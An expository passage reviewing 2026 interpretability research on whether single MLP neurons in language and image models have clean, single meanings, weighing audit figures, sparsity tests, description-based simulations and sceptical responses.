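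The same trick fails for neurons. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1. Applying ReLU gives 1 and 0, and then rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71. Rotating first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The order matters for every rotation except those that only reorder the neurons, so a rotated layer would compute something else. ReLU therefore fixes the axes whatever the data look like, whereas independent component analysis needs non-Gaussian data to fix them. Factor indeterminacy does not arise either, since a researcher can read each neuron's activation exactly.

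Neurons have some claim to being organised by construction, because each one adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). But a fixed axis can have several meanings, as with the neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects less mixing in MLP neurons than in the residual stream, because there is more need to save space in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, instead start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

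### What single neurons appear to do

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view it disputes. A neuron's activation in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, can be positive or negative, and the paper treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. Preliminary audits suggested that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

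Part of the change comes from counting differently. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures arise when what a neuron responds to expands in small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now explains a famous neuron's response to both cats and cars by a V shape they share.

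This kind of explanation is hard to test after the fact, because an inventive reader can connect almost any two things. The steps of the "diy" neuron are better evidence than the V shape, because one can watch them happen during training. The 90% would be easier to judge if we knew how often readers also find "one job" in a secret mix of two neurons' texts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

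The experiments with InceptionV1, an older image model, are more persuasive. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with newer design elements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% were. So at least in this model, much of the difficulty of interpreting neurons came from the design rather than a shortage of neurons.

*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

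In a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They agree that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

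The simulation is the best of these tests, because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the model. Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most from random text is much easier, but *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that descriptions of neurons in small, ordinary transformers had accuracies of only .565 to .667 on a similar test, where guessing would give .5. Descriptions of neurons in a transformer designed to have few active neurons scored .866. The two papers used different models and different ways of writing descriptions, so it is unclear whether modern neurons are cleaner or the newer descriptions are better.

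*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 were not understood, as in Cammarata's audits of a different model, that would leave more than 8,000 unexplained neurons for every token. The figure of 92.2% also leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

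In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They read each neuron's output with the J-lens, a linear map that translates an intermediate state into the concepts it represents and is computed by averaging over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap then checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

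A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" in texts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would see two unrelated subjects, even though the neuron's output is the same in both.

The 1% concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion, not the share of neurons with more than one meaning, so a neuron that responds to unrelated subjects can pass, as the "John" neuron does. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey say is affected by noisy positions in its average. The interventions partly check the lens's readings. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when Shone and Dunlap moved them to most other layers, which would be surprising if the readings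 were artefacts of one layer's lens.

They also found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, which supports the claim of specific effects. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still work out from them how the model recalled it, though not from any one neuron.
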